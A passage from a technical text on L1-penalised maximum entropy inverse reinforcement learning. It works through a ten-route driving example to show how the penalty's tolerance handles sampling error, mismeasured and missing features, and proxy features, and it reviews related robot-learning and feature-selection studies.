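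At the solution, no small change in any weight can raise the penalised likelihood. The slope of L in the direction of w_j is μ_D,j − μ_j(w), and the slope of λ|w_j| is λ or −λ except at zero, where the penalty has a kink. So

μ_D,j − μ_j(w) = λ if w_j > 0, and −λ if w_j < 0

|μ_D,j − μ_j(w)| ≤ λ if w_j = 0

If a feature's weight is nonzero, the mismatch on that feature equals the full tolerance, λ, and the sign of the weight determines its direction. For example, if the weight on motorway miles is positive, the model drives exactly λ fewer of them than the demonstrator. If the weight is zero, the mismatch is within the tolerance without any weight on that feature. When the mismatch is strictly less than λ, the weight stays at zero if the demonstrations change slightly, so the zero isn't a numerical accident, as Dudík and colleagues point out.

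The tolerance also keeps the weights finite. For the earlier driver who never takes an extra left turn, the unpenalised weight goes towards minus infinity. With λ = 0.1, the fitted model gives the turn a probability of 0.1, and the weight stops at −log 9, about −2.20.

Other penalties correspond to other tolerances. Langlois, Buch and Darbon (2024) derive the optimality conditions for a general convex penalty in *Efficient first-order algorithms for large-scale, non-smooth maximum entropy models* and apply several such penalties to wildfire prediction.

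| Penalty on the weights | What it allows in the feature expectations |
|---|---|
| None | No mismatch |
| λ times the sum of absolute weights (L1) | Up to λ for each feature |
| λ times the length of the weight vector | Mismatches whose vector has length at most λ |
| λ times the largest absolute weight | Absolute mismatches that add up to at most λ |
| λ/2 times the sum of squared weights | Any mismatch, at a cost of its square divided by 2λ |

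Under the squared penalty, feature j has a mismatch of λw_j, so w_j is exactly zero only if the feature matches exactly. The L1 penalty produces more zeros because a weight can be zero whenever its feature's mismatch is at most λ in absolute value.

All of this also holds when outcomes are uncertain. For maximum causal entropy IRL, Gleave and Toyer derive the reward weights as multipliers on the matching constraint, and giving each feature two multipliers adds the same λ‖w‖₁. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) proves that with linear rewards, maximising likelihood and maximising entropy give the same optimal value. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) extends the duality to large populations whose members respond to one another. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement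 Learning* (2023) uses a related method to learn costs from agents who obey unstated rules. The method limits the feature mismatch, and its multipliers can't be negative.

### The ten routes with a penalty

In the ten-route example, the driver takes slow routes on 72.8% of trips. With a penalty, the learner that sees only slowness takes them on 72.8% − λ of trips as long as that is above 50%, and the weight on slowness is

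w = ln[(0.7285 − λ)/(0.2715 + λ)]

| λ | Weight on slowness | Slow routes | Clear routes | Shortfall in reward per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 72.8% | 63.7% | 0.49 |
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 67.8% | 60.7% | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 62.8% | 57.7% | 0.61 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 52.8% | 51.7% | 0.73 |
| above 0.228 | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.76 |

As λ grows, the weight on slowness falls towards its correct value of zero, but the learner drives worse. Slowness was the learner's only clue to where the pedestrians were, and the penalty makes the learner rely on it less without replacing it. The smaller weight would help in a town where the slow routes were the crowded ones, but the demonstrations contain no information about whether the learner will drive in such a town.

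### Sampling error, mismeasured features and missing features

"Absorbing feature errors" can mean three different things, and the tolerance deals with them very unequally.

**Sampling error.** The learner estimates μ_D from a finite number m of demonstrations. Suppose the demonstrations are independent and every feature total lies between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality says that a sample average misses the true average by more than λ with probability at most 2exp(−2mλ²). With k features, the chance that any of them misses by that much is at most k times as large. Setting this chance equal to a small number η and solving for λ gives

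λ = √(ln(2k/η)/(2m))

With this λ, Dudík and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − η, the fitted distribution P_fit satisfies

D(P_D‖P_fit) ≤ D(P_D‖P_w) + 2λ‖w‖₁ for every w

For 15 features, 1,000 demonstrations and η = 0.05, the formula gives λ = 0.057. Doubling the number of features raises this only to 0.060, and collecting a hundred times as much data reduces it to 0.0057. A designer can therefore afford a long list of candidate features, provided that a model with small total weight fits well. (If the features lie between 0 and 1 at every step and the totals are discounted, the range of a total is 1/(1 − γ), and λ grows by the same factor.)

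The guarantee compares the fit only with other models that use the same features. In the ten-route example, no weight on slowness brings the divergence below 0.219. With one feature and 1,000 trips, the formula gives λ = 0.043, and the guarantee puts the fit's divergence within 0.085 of that minimum. More trips shrink the 0.085 but not the 0.219. They also reduce λ, so the penalty shrinks the wrong weight less. If the sample averages are exact, the fitted weight on slowness is 0.78 after 1,000 trips and 0.97 after 100,000, approaching its unpenalized value of 0.99.

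**Mismeasured features.** Suppose the learner's map correctly shows which routes are slow, but the device in the driver's car logs one slow trip in ten as fast. As the log grows, the recorded share of slow trips converges on 65.6% instead of the true 72.8%. The penalty λ must be at least 0.073 for the true share to lie within the tolerance, however long the log is. The sampling formula gives a λ that is already too small at 1,000 trips and shrinks further as more trips are logged.

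A large enough λ still doesn't recover the truth. With λ = 0.073, the tolerance covers 58.3% to 72.8%. The maximum entropy fit takes the most even distribution in that range, 58.3% slow trips, which is further from the truth than the faulty log was. The penalty stops the learner from relying on a wrong number, but it always moves the fit towards indifference, whether the device reads too high or too low. If the designer knows the direction of the error, correcting the log is better.

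*Maximum Entropy Model Correction in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) handles inexact averages with the squared penalty, whose strength can depend on their accuracy. The same idea works for the L1 penalty if each feature has its own tolerance λ_j, with a larger tolerance for features the designer trusts less.

An error in the feature map is a different problem. If the learner records φ̃(s) where the true features are φ(s), the recorded features leave out w*·(φ(s) − φ̃(s)) of the reward. Unless other weights on the recorded features can make up for it, this is a residual like any other, although a known bound on the measurement error also bounds its size.

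A missing feature causes no mismatch for the tolerance to absorb. Without a penalty, the learner whose only feature is slowness reproduces the driver's 72.8% exactly. Its mistake concerns pedestrians, which no constraint covers. Omitting feature j is equivalent to including it with an unlimited tolerance, because a large enough λ_j forces w_j to zero and removes the constraint on that feature.

When the missing feature is added to the ten-route example, making the list complete, the penalty removes the weight on slowness. Suppose the learner measures both slowness and keeping clear, with λ = 0.1 for each. The weight on keeping clear is then 1.27, and the model keeps clear on 78.1% of trips, 10 percentage points below the driver's 88.1%. Even with no weight on slowness, 66.8% of the model's trips are slow. That is only 6 points below the driver's share, within the 10 points that λ allows,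 so the weight on slowness is exactly zero. The same λ left a weight of 0.53 on slowness when the list lacked keeping clear, which explains the driver's choices better.

### What the tolerance does to the guarantee on value

The bound on lost value from the unpenalised case is easy to adapt. If the learner's policy π has feature expectations within λ of μ_D for every feature, the part of the reward that the features express differs between the two policies by

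w*·(μ_D − μ(π)) ≤ Σ |w*_j| λ = λ‖w*‖₁

The residual adds at most 2‖ε‖∞/(1 − γ), as before. So

V(π_D) − V(π) ≤ λ‖w*‖₁ + 2‖ε‖∞/(1 − γ)

Komanduru and Honorio's argument about estimated transitions depends on the same step: if the error in each coordinate is limited, its effect scales with an L1 norm. If the learner has only an estimate of μ_D, with an error of up to λ in each coordinate, the first term doubles.

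No choice of λ reduces the second term. Suppose there are 15 features, γ = 0.9, ‖w*‖₁ = 1 and ‖ε‖∞ = 0.1. With λ chosen by the sampling formula for η = 0.05, the doubled first term is about 1.13 after 1,000 demonstrations and 0.11 after 100,000. The residual's term is 2 in both cases. Collecting more demonstrations is still a sensible way to improve the guarantee after the first 1,000, but by 100,000 nearly all of the remaining bound comes from what the features leave out.

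As before, the bound holds for any split of R*. When λ is large, the split that gives the smallest bound tends to have small weights and a larger remainder, but the second term is always at least 2/(1 − γ) times the features' representation error.

In the ten-route example, the true weight on slowness is zero, so the first term is zero and the bound is 2 at every λ, while the actual shortfall rises from 0.49 to 0.76. The bound doesn't account for the help that slowness provides as a proxy, so it doesn't reflect the loss when the penalty removes that help.

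### A sparse correction for each state

An L1 penalty can also apply to the residual itself. The reward becomes

R(s) = w·φ(s) + δ(s)

with a free correction δ(s) for every state. Without a penalty on δ, the corrections could express any reward at all and the features would be redundant. The penalised fit maximises

L(w, δ) − λ‖w‖₁ − κ Σₛ |δ(s)|

where κ is a second penalty strength. Ng and Russell's first program, which penalises a separate reward for each state, is close to the special case with no features, although it maximises a margin instead of a likelihood.

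The duality applies to the corrections too, because the correction for state s is the weight on a feature that is 1 in s and 0 everywhere else. The expectation of that feature is the discounted number of visits to s. The fit therefore has to match the demonstrator's discounted visits to every state to within κ and the listed feature expectations to within λ. A correction is nonzero only where the listed features alone would leave a mismatch in visits larger than κ.

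Per-state corrections work best when the residual sits in a few busy states. If drivers avoid one crossing outside a school for a reason that no feature captures, a negative correction there accounts for the detours without distorting the weights on road type or speed. The corrections work poorly when the residual is spread thinly over many states. With 15 features, 10,000 states and 1,000 demonstrations, adding 10,000 corrections raises the tolerance given by the sampling formula only from 0.057 to 0.080 of all discounted visits. But the average state receives just 0.0001 of the visits, so nearly every error in visits falls inside the tolerance. Tolerances scaled to how much the visits to each state vary would be finer, though a rarely visited state would still provide little evidence.

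In the ten-route example, each route can play the part of a state. With λ = 0.1 for slowness and κ = 0.05 for the corrections, the fit is

- a weight of 0.82 on slowness,
- a correction of +0.72 for the one fast route that keeps clear of pedestrians,
- a correction of −0.63 for the one slow route that goes through them,
- and no correction for the other eight routes.

The learner now keeps clear on 68.1% of trips, up from 57.7% with the same λ and no corrections. The corrections fall on the two routes where slowness is misleading. But the weight on slowness rises from 0.53 to 0.82, even though the correct weight is zero. It rises because slowness is a better summary of the remaining routes once the corrections account for the exceptions.

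Weaker penalties make this worse. If both penalties shrink towards zero in the same proportion, the fit reproduces the driver's choices exactly and keeps clear on 88.1% of trips. But it does so with a weight of 2 on slowness and two corrections, +2 and −2, which describe a driver who loves slow routes and makes two exceptions. The true account puts no weight on slowness and needs a correction of 2 on each of the five clear routes. The false account has the lower penalty, 0.4 compared with 0.5 at λ = 0.1 and κ = 0.05.

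On the original ten routes, these two accounts predict the same behaviour. In a new town they don't, because each correction applies to only one state. The learner can't tell how the two corrected routes differ from the others, since slowness is the only feature it has. Only the weight of 2 on slowness carries over, so the learner would take any given slow route 7.4 times as often as a given fast one, whether or not the slow route was full of pedestrians.

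## Choosing the candidate features and the strength of the penalty

In the ten-route example, the L1 penalty removed the weight on slowness once keeping clear was among the candidate features. A designer who doesn't know what matters can therefore list many candidates and let the penalty discard the ones that don't help. How well this works depends on which features are listed, their units, and the penalty's strength, λ.

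### The procedure

The designer starts with a wide pool of candidates, because leaving out a needed feature does far more harm than including an unnecessary one. With 1,000 demonstrations, going from 15 candidates to 150 raises the required tolerance only from 0.057 to 0.066. Near-duplicates are worth merging, though. If two features are identical, every way of splitting the weight between them gives the same penalty as long as both parts have the same sign, so the split in the fitted weights is meaningless.

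Next, the designer puts the candidates on a common scale. The penalty depends on the size of each weight, which depends on the feature's units. Recording a distance in kilometres instead of metres makes its weight, and therefore its penalty, a thousand times larger. The usual remedy is to divide each feature by its standard deviation. There is a statistical reason to calculate this over the demonstrations. The average of a feature over m trips has a standard error equal to its standard deviation divided by √m, so after this scaling the same λ allows a mismatch of the same number of standard errors in every feature. However, if a driver almost never goes near pedestrians, the standard deviation of that feature is tiny, and dividing by it nearly exempts the feature from the penalty. If the driver never goes near them, the standard deviation is zero and the division is impossible. Using the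 standard deviation over all feasible trajectories avoids both problems.

The designer then fits the weights for a range of λ. A natural starting value is the largest mismatch between the demonstrator's feature expectations and those of a model with all weights at zero. At that λ or above, every weight is zero. As λ falls, features enter one after another, and each fit can start from the previous weights.

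The designer chooses among these fits by scoring them on demonstrations not used for fitting. The natural score is the average log-likelihood, w·μ − log Z(w), with μ computed from the held-out trips. Holding out whole trips is better than holding out single turns, and holding out whole drivers is better still, because choices made on one trip or by one person tend to be alike.

This score tends to be highest at a λ that is too small for selecting features. A penalty strong enough to exclude every useless feature also shrinks the useful weights, which makes the predictions worse. In the ten-route example with both features and unlimited data, the score is −2.008 per trip at λ = 0.1 and −1.975 with no penalty, even though both fits put weight only on keeping clear. For a fairer comparison, the designer can take the features with nonzero weight at each λ, refit them without the penalty, and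 score the refitted models. In this example the two scores are then equal, so the designer can pick the larger λ.

Held-out demonstrations from the same place don't reveal that a feature is a proxy, because the proxy works just as well on them. Suppose the same driver also drives in a second town, where one of the five clear routes is slow and four of the five routes through pedestrians are slow. A learner that measures only slowness gives it a weight of 0.99 in the first town, which raises the score from −2.303 to −2.194. In the second town, the same weight lowers the score from −2.303 to −2.645. Choosing λ on trips from the second town would therefore set the weight on slowness to zero. If the candidate features include keeping clear of pedestrians, a weight of 2 on that feature scores −1.975 in both towns.

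Holding out entire environments, as well as demonstrations, can reveal when a proxy is standing in for a missing feature, but only if the two are related differently in the held-out environment. Using several environments for fitting can also help. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends Ng and Russell's preference for sparse rewards with wide margins from one environment to a sequence of them, so that a single reward has to explain the behaviour in all of them.

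The last step is to refit the surviving features without the penalty, because λ shrinks their weights as well as removing other features. The refit brings back the infinite weights that appear when a demonstrator never takes some option, so it may still need a cap or a mild squared penalty. If it uses the same trips as the selection, its standard errors are too small, because the selection favours features that happened to look important in those trips. If the surviving features include a proxy for something missing from the pool, the refit also restores the proxy's full weight. For the learner whose only feature is slowness, the weight goes from 0.53 at λ = 0.1 back to 0.99.

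### Why the penalty picks the right feature, and when it doesn't

With both features in the pool and λ = 0.1, keeping clear is the only feature with a nonzero weight, 1.27. Refitting that weight without the penalty gives 2, the driver's true weight, and raises the share of clear routes from 78.1% to 88.1%.

The selection works because moving trips between clear routes and the others changes the share of slow trips by less than the share of clear trips. The fraction of slow routes is 0.8 among clear routes and 0.2 among the others. If a model moves some share of its trips from clear routes to the others without changing its choices within each group, its share of slow trips therefore falls by 0.6 times as much. The penalty leaves the share of clear trips short by λ, so the share of slow trips is short by 0.6λ. That is within the tolerance of λ, so slowness needs no weight. The argument doesn't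 depend on the value of λ, so as λ decreases, keeping clear enters at 0.381 and slowness never enters.

Statisticians know the general version of this argument from the lasso. According to *Greedy Algorithms for Sparse Reinforcement Learning* (2012), Tibshirani introduced the lasso in 1996 as a form of linear regression that limits ‖w‖₁, which is equivalent to choosing w to minimise

‖y − Xw‖² + β‖w‖₁

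where y holds the outcomes, X the features and β the strength of the penalty. Reinforcement learning researchers later used it to select features for predicting the value of states.

The lasso picks out the right features reliably only under what statisticians call the irrepresentable condition. Let S be the set of features with nonzero true weights, and let C be the covariance matrix of all the features. For every feature j outside S, the condition requires

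|C_jS C_SS⁻¹ sign(w_S)| < 1

Here C_SS holds the covariances among the relevant features, C_jS holds their covariances with the irrelevant feature j, and sign(w_S) lists the signs of the relevant weights. If we linearly regress feature j on the relevant features and multiply each coefficient by the sign of the corresponding true weight, the sum of the products must lie between −1 and 1.

The same expression appears in a maximum entropy fit when λ is small. The penalty leaves each relevant feature with a mismatch of λ in the direction of its weight. The weights therefore fall short of their true values by about λC_SS⁻¹ sign(w_S), and this shortfall creates a mismatch of λC_jS C_SS⁻¹ sign(w_S) in feature j. If that mismatch is larger than λ in absolute value, feature j needs a weight of its own. This is an approximation because the covariances are computed under the model and usually change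 with the weights. In the ten-route example, the expression is exactly 0.6 at every λ.

The number 0.6 depends on the units. Suppose the designer records keeping clear as 0.5 instead of 1, so that its true weight is 4. A tolerance of 0.1 in the recorded feature now allows an error of 0.2 in the share of clear routes. The share of slow routes would then fall short by 0.12, more than the tolerance allows, so slowness re-enters with a weight of 0.13. Slowness enters whenever the recorded value for a clear route is below 0.6.

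| Recorded value for a clear route | True weight on keeping clear | Fit at λ = 0.1: keeping clear | Fit at λ = 0.1: slowness | After the refit | Clear routes after the refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.27 | 0 | Keeping clear 2 | 88.1% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1.36 | 0.13 | Keeping clear 4, slowness 0 | 88.1% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0 | 0.53 | Slowness 0.99 | 63.7% |

With a recorded value of 0.5, the refit repairs the damage because the penalty still keeps the feature for keeping clear. With a recorded value of 0.1, the penalty discards the right feature and keeps the proxy, and the refit makes the proxy's weight larger. A larger λ can have the same result in the halved units, because slowness is the only feature kept when λ is between about 0.174 and 0.228.

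Keeping one feature too many does little harm by comparison. With 1,000 trips and the original units, refitting with both features instead of only the keeping-clear feature raises the standard error of the keeping-clear weight from 0.098 to 0.109. A smaller λ is therefore safer when the designer is unsure.

Dividing each feature by its standard deviation solves the problem when only one feature matters, because the expression is then the correlation between the relevant feature and the irrelevant one, which can't exceed 1 in size. With two relevant features, this scaling can still fail. Suppose a driver values keeping clear and avoiding tolls, which are uncorrelated but each have a correlation of 0.6 with trip time. The correlations add up to 1.2, so trip time gets a weight even though the driver doesn't care about it and all three features are on the same scale. If the driver liked toll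 roads instead, the two contributions would cancel and trip time would get no weight.

### The strongest case for the penalty

When the pool contains everything that matters, the penalty allows a learner to consider many features without needing many more demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng prove how many demonstrations are enough for their own method, which has no L1 penalty. If the absolute true weights add up to at most 1, their learner falls short of the expert by no more than ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, given

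m ≥ 2k log(2k/δ) / (ε(1 − γ))²

demonstrations. The factor k appears because they bound the straight-line distance between two lists of feature expectations, to which every feature's error contributes.

A penalised maximum entropy fit limits the error in each feature separately. Its shortfall is at most 2λ‖w*‖₁ when λ covers the sampling error and nothing is missing. With the absolute true weights again adding up to at most 1, setting 2λ equal to ε and using the sampling formula for λ gives

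m ≥ 2 log(2k/δ) / (ε(1 − γ))²

which is smaller by a factor of k. For 64 features, δ = 0.05 and an ε equal to a tenth of the largest possible value, 1/(1 − γ), the requirement falls from about 100,000 demonstrations to about 1,600. If a designer somehow knew that only six of the 64 features mattered, the penalised fit would need about 1,100. Not knowing which six matter therefore raises the requirement by less than half. These numbers are sufficient, not necessary.

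Not every method that uses an L1 norm needs so few samples. Komanduru and Honorio prove a guarantee for rewards set separately for each state, and the number of samples it requires grows roughly with the square of the number of states, because errors in the estimated transitions accumulate.

Abbeel and Ng also tested how much it helps to know the right features. They divided a 128 × 128 gridworld into 64 square regions, each with its own feature. Each region's weight had a 90% chance of being zero and was otherwise a random positive number, so six or seven regions had nonzero weights on average. Each move had a 30% chance of failing and sending the agent in a random direction. One learner used all 64 features, and another was told which regions had nonzero rewards but not how large those rewards were.

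Averaged over 20 such worlds, the informed learner needed fewer demonstrations than the learner with all 64 features. But the learner with all 64 also came close to the expert after only a few demonstrations, far sooner than three methods that imitated the expert's actions directly. The gap between the two learners shows roughly how many demonstrations a perfect selection method could save on this task. Both learners always had every feature that mattered, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when one is missing.

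### The penalty in robot learning

Robot designers had a practical reason to want long lists of candidate features, because it is hard to say in advance what makes an arm movement good. In *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation*, Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues (2013) used an L1 penalty to select features for a robot's cost function, which is a reward with the sign reversed. Their method assumes only that a demonstration is better than nearby trajectories, not that it is the best possible. According to *inverse optimal control*, a project description from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the researchers wanted to specify a broad range of basis functions and use the penalty to select among them.

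Kalakrishnan and colleagues tried the method on two problems: choosing joint angles when many combinations put the hand in the same place, and planning whole movements for grasping and manipulation. They report that it outperformed earlier algorithms in high-dimensional settings.

A more recent method from some of the same circle uses the penalty differently. Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025), in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, learn from a single demonstration. They start with small weights, compute the best trajectory for the current weights, and look for a change Δw that makes the demonstration more probable relative to that trajectory. They then accept the change only if it brings the next trajectory closer to the demonstration in its features or its cost. The penalty is an elastic net, which combines the L1 and squared penalties:

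λ‖Δw‖₁ + (β/2)‖Δw‖²

This penalty applies to the change in the weights, not to the weights themselves, so it encourages the fit to adjust a few weights at a time but doesn't push any of them towards zero. A feature that the fit never adjusts keeps its starting weight of 0.01. λ still acts as a tolerance, because the procedure can stop once the slope for every weight is within λ of zero, but it doesn't make the reward sparse. With λ = 10⁻⁶ and β = 10⁻², the L1 part is also very weak, and the squared part pulls harder for any change larger than 0.0001.

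The method did well in three simulated tasks in which a point had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. Its trajectories had true costs 1%, 19% and 13% above the lowest possible. An older method related to Kalakrishnan's failed to reach the target in two of the three tasks. In one task, the researchers also tested versions of their method with parts removed. Adding the elastic net to a version that used only shortened copies of the trajectories improved its behaviour, but some trajectories still hit obstacles, and the full method worked best. This test doesn't separate the effect of the L1 penalty from that of the squared penalty.

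The researchers then dropped the elastic net for a simulated robot arm with 37 cost features, though selection might seem most useful there. They limited every weight to between 0 and 1 and considered the elastic net unnecessary with those limits. The resulting movement had a cost 14% above the optimum. When they rearranged the obstacles and the target, the learned movement had twice the true cost of the optimal one. But the optimal movement hit the obstacles and the learned one didn't, because the researchers had tuned the true cost for the original arrangement.

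In all these simulations, Mehrdad and colleagues generated the demonstration from a weighted sum of the same features that the learner had. Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2025) later applied the method to people in *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They used motion capture to record people pointing at targets, divided each movement into phases, and fitted a separate combination of seven candidate costs to each phase. Nobody knows which costs govern human reaching, so the seven candidates may well leave some out, but there is no known true reward to check the results against.

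### Few changes over time and few underlying features

Sparsity can also mean that a reward rarely changes. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) study agents whose rewards vary over time, such as an animal that explores, becomes thirsty and then goes home. They look for the reward that explains the agent's policy with the fewest switches. An L1 penalty on the differences between consecutive rewards would be the standard approximation, but an exact solution is practical here. Their algorithm works backwards from the end, extending each interval as far as one constant reward can explain the behaviour in it before starting another.

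When the policies are estimated, the method allows the action probabilities to differ from the observed frequencies by an amount based on the sample size. This tolerance works much like λ. On a 5 × 5 grid with 50 time steps and five true switches, the algorithm found all five from 8 million trajectories, an average of 3.5 from 1 million and 1.1 from 200,000. It never reported more switches than there were, so with less data it returned a simpler reward. The method needs an enormous amount of data for 25 cells, partly because it estimates a separate policy for every time step.

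Shehab and colleagues have another method for rewards that are a weighted sum of a few unknown features, with weights that change over time. They make the reward at each time a column of a matrix. If K features account for all the rewards, the matrix has rank at most K. Minimising the rank directly is hard, so they minimise the nuclear norm, which applies the L1 penalty to the matrix's singular values instead of its entries.

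They tested this with two features, being at home and being at the water. They learned the reward from an exact policy in an open grid, then predicted behaviour in grids with barriers or with cells that were hard to leave. With barriers, their learned reward gave an average log-likelihood of −1.252, compared with −1.250 for the true reward and −1.324 for ordinary maximum entropy IRL with a constant reward. With hard-to-leave cells, the corresponding figures were −1.244, −1.222 and −1.328. The ordinary method had the true features, so its disadvantage came from assuming constant weights.

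This approach has no candidate pool that could lack a feature, because the reward can take any value for each state and action. But it relies on the weights changing over time to separate the features. If the weights never changed, every column would be the same, the rank would be 1, and the single recovered "feature" would be the reward itself.

### Selecting features without an L1 penalty

Structural risk minimisation compares whole sets of features instead of shrinking individual weights. In *Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization*, Qu, He and colleagues (2023) score each set by adding two terms. The first measures how far the demonstrations are from optimal under the best reward in the set. If the expert is optimal, no small change to the policy can increase the return, so the gradient of the return should be zero. The estimated size of this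 gradient therefore serves as the error. The second term is a bound on how well the set can fit noise. It grows with the number and size of the features and shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of demonstrations.

Qu and colleagues require the weights to be nonnegative and add up to 1. Every candidate reward therefore has the same L1 norm, so an L1 penalty could not distinguish between them. They use the penalty on flexibility instead, which, like an L1 penalty, depends on the units of the features.

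They tested the method on a simulated control problem whose true reward was quadratic in the state and the action. There were five nested sets:

1. linear terms only,
2. the linear terms and the squares and products of the state variables,
3. the same for the action variables as well,
4. all of these and cubic terms in the state,
5. all of these and cubic terms in the action.

With 1,000 trajectories, the average score over 50 runs was best for set 3, the smallest set that contains the true reward, though individual runs occasionally chose set 1 or 2. Those two sets lack features that matter, so their higher error shows the effect of missing features. The error changed little after set 3. But the candidates always included a set with the right features. If the larger sets had also lacked a needed feature, the error could still have levelled off, at a higher value.

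Another approach ranks the candidates before fitting any reward. In a maximum entropy model, the log-probability of a trajectory is its reward plus a constant, so a feature in the reward should help predict how probable a trajectory is. In *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024) use all the state variables, their squares and their pairwise products as candidates. Matching the averages of these features also matches the means and covariances of the states. The researchers estimate the probability of each demonstrated trajectory from how common its states are in the data. They rank each candidate by its F-statistic, which measures how strongly it is related to the log-probability, and fit a reward using the highest-ranked ones, without a penalty.

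An F-statistic doesn't depend on units, so halving the scale of a feature doesn't change the ranking. But testing one feature at a time ignores what the others already explain. In the ten-route example with 1,000 trips and exact log-probabilities, slowness has an F-statistic of about 236, compared with about 1 for a typical unrelated feature, so a significance test would keep slowness. Only the ranking helps, because the keeping-clear feature predicts the log-probabilities perfectly and therefore comes first.

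The three control tasks gave mixed evidence for selection. The table shows the average true reward of the learned policies (higher is better).

| Task | Selected features | All candidates | Hand-picked features | Benchmark trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −217 | −221 | −214 | −157 |
| CartPole | 455 | 115 | 93 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −135 | −132 | −500 | −74 |

Feature selection made a large difference only in CartPole, where the learner balances a pole on a moving cart. In the other two tasks, using every candidate feature earned about the same reward as using the selected ones, although the selected ones brought the distribution of states closer to the expert's. The true reward in the Pendulum task includes a penalty for torque, but the candidate features describe only the state. No run included torque, so the results don't show how much of the gap to the benchmark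 is due to its absence.

A follow-up, *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues, 2024), tested missing features more widely, adding cubic terms and using four simulated walking and running robots. For the HalfCheetah robot, 17 state variables produce 1,139 candidate features, far more than the 150 demonstrations. The researchers scaled each state variable to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 and used cross-validation when selecting features. To reduce overfitting, they also added some poor trajectories labeled as low-probability. The final rewards had between 10 and 20 terms.

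The true reward for all four robots depended on the distance moved forward and the torque applied, and the researchers hid both the forward position and the torque from the learner. The learned policies still earned 73% of the expert's true reward for the Hopper and the Walker2d and 81% for the HalfCheetah. For the Ant they earned slightly more than the expert, but the results varied so much that the difference means little. Policies learned with the state variables alone as features earned 42% for the Hopper, 27% for the Walker2d, 72% for the HalfCheetah and 85% for the Ant.

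The missing position was easy to replace, since forward speed was among the candidates and determines how far a robot moves in each time step. The HalfCheetah's learned reward had a large positive weight on forward speed. When the researchers doubled or halved this weight, the robot ran faster or slower. Torque has no substitute as close as that. Negative weights on the speeds of some joints may stand in for a penalty on torque, but a joint can need a lot of torque while hardly moving, for example when it supports the robot's weight.

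## How penalised weights mislead about what the demonstrator values

Someone who read the walking robots' learned rewards as lists of preferences might conclude that the experts disliked moving some joints quickly, but those weights may only have stood in for the hidden penalty on torque. This substitution can be harmless when the goal is to train a policy, but it gives the wrong answer about what the expert valued. An L1 penalty makes that answer more convincing because a short list of weights looks like an explanation.

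### A proxy can look like a value

Suppose the learner whose only feature is slowness moves to the second town, where only one of the five slow routes is clear. The driver would still keep clear on 88.1% of trips there. The learner does much worse:

| λ used in the first town | Weight on slowness | Clear routes, first town | Clear routes, second town |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 63.7% | 36.3% |
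| 0.1 | 0.53 | 57.7% | 42.3% |
| above 0.228 | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The penalty limits the harm, because a learner with a smaller weight on slowness relies on it less. But a weight of 0.53 still looks like a preference for slow routes, if a milder one, and the penalty doesn't reveal what caused it.

The table assumes that the learner chooses routes with the probabilities the fitted model gives. If the learner instead always takes a route with the highest learned reward, the penalty helps only if it shrinks the weight to exactly zero. With any positive weight, this learner picks among the slow routes, so it keeps clear on 80% of trips in the first town and 20% in the second.

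Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a medical example. Doctors always choose Treatment A for patients with low blood pressure, a quarter of all patients, and Treatment B for everyone else. The records omit blood pressure. Conventional IRL may then assign B the higher reward, which implies that a quarter of the doctors acted suboptimally. In a maximum entropy fit, the weight on B is log 3, or 1.10, and an L1 penalty with λ = 0.1 reduces it to 0.62. The penalised fit therefore makes the doctors look as if they mildly prefer B and are often careless, when they follow a strict rule and have no general preference for either treatment.

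Benac and colleagues point out that whether one blames the doctors or suspects the records depends on prior beliefs about which is more trustworthy.

### A dislike can look like a liking, or like indifference

For the ten routes, the error in the weight on slowness has an exact formula. Let b be the driver's true weight on slowness, with keeping clear still worth 2. Four clear routes and one other are slow, and one clear route and four others are fast, so the odds that the driver takes a slow route are

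eᵇ(4e² + 1)/(e² + 4) = 2.68eᵇ

The unpenalised weight is the logarithm of these odds, ŵ = b + 0.99. Omitting the keeping-clear feature therefore adds 0.99 to the weight whether the driver likes slow routes, dislikes them or doesn't care.

| True weight on slowness | Fitted weight, no penalty | Fitted weight, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| −0.5 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| −0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| −1.5 | −0.51 | −0.10 |
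| −2 | −1.01 | −0.55 |

The driver whose true weight on slowness is −0.5 appears to like slow routes when λ is small and to be indifferent to them when λ is above 0.12, so no λ gives the correct sign. At λ = 0.1, the fitted weight is zero for every driver whose true weight lies between −1.39 and −0.58, while an indifferent driver gets a fitted weight of 0.53. A fitted weight of zero at that λ is therefore evidence that the driver dislikes slow routes.

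In the second town, the error goes in the opposite direction. The formula there is ŵ = b − 0.99, so the same driver, with a true weight of −0.5, gets a fitted weight of −1.49.

A complete feature list removes this error but not the risk of mistaking a dislike for indifference. If the learner measures both slowness and keeping clear, the unpenalised fit gives the correct weights of −0.5 on slowness and 2 on keeping clear. But any λ above 0.055 sets the weight on slowness to zero, because keeping clear alone then accounts for the driver's share of slow trips to within the tolerance. With two features and η = 0.05, the sampling formula gives a λ above this threshold when there are fewer than about 720 trips. Refitting without slowness then gives keeping clear a weight of 1.70 instead of 2.

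### What a zero weight can mean

The L1 penalty sets some reward weights to exactly zero. A weight can be zero because the demonstrator doesn't care about that feature, but the ten-route example shows several other ways to get a zero.

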